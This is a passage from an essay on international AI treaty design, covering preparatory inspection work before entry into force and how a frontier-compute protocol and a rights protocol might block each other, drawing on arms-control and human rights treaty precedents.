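Governments can use the wait for entry into force to prepare. The nuclear test-ban treaty isn't in force, yet its preparatory commission has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. A similar commission for AI could train inspectors, test sensors and register chips in willing countries. If an accident later led the United States or China to change its position, governments could start inspections within weeks.

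A framework could do harm if governments cited it as proof that they had acted. A minister who could announce twenty ratifications of a duty to report incidents might see less need for a training limit. The best protection is probably to publish the text of the frontier protocol alongside the framework, so that everyone can see what the framework leaves out.

### If one protocol blocks the other

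Governments can still block work after both protocols are in force if the protocols share a budget or agenda. Russia held up the whole Geneva conference on its first day by refusing to approve the agenda. In an AI framework, a government angry about a report on its cameras might do the same to a meeting on chip inspections. The weapons treaty partly addresses this problem by allowing only the parties to a protocol to amend it. An AI treaty could extend that rule to all decisions about a protocol, so that only the parties to the frontier protocol set its agenda, budget and compute limit.

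Blocking is harder to prevent while the texts are still being negotiated. If governments insist on adopting both protocols on the same day, the slower one delays the other, as happened for years with the two human rights covenants. Opening each protocol for signature as soon as it is ready avoids this delay. A two-thirds vote could also settle the text of the rights protocol over a few governments' objections, but it would help less with the frontier protocol, which needs American and Chinese consent in any case.

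Separate timing would take away whatever bargaining power a package gave the rights advocates. They could ask for a fixed date by which the rights protocol must come to a majority vote, which would be worth more than an open-ended promise of talks like the one in the biological weapons treaty. But this would guarantee only a text, and the governments with the largest camera networks could decline to sign it.
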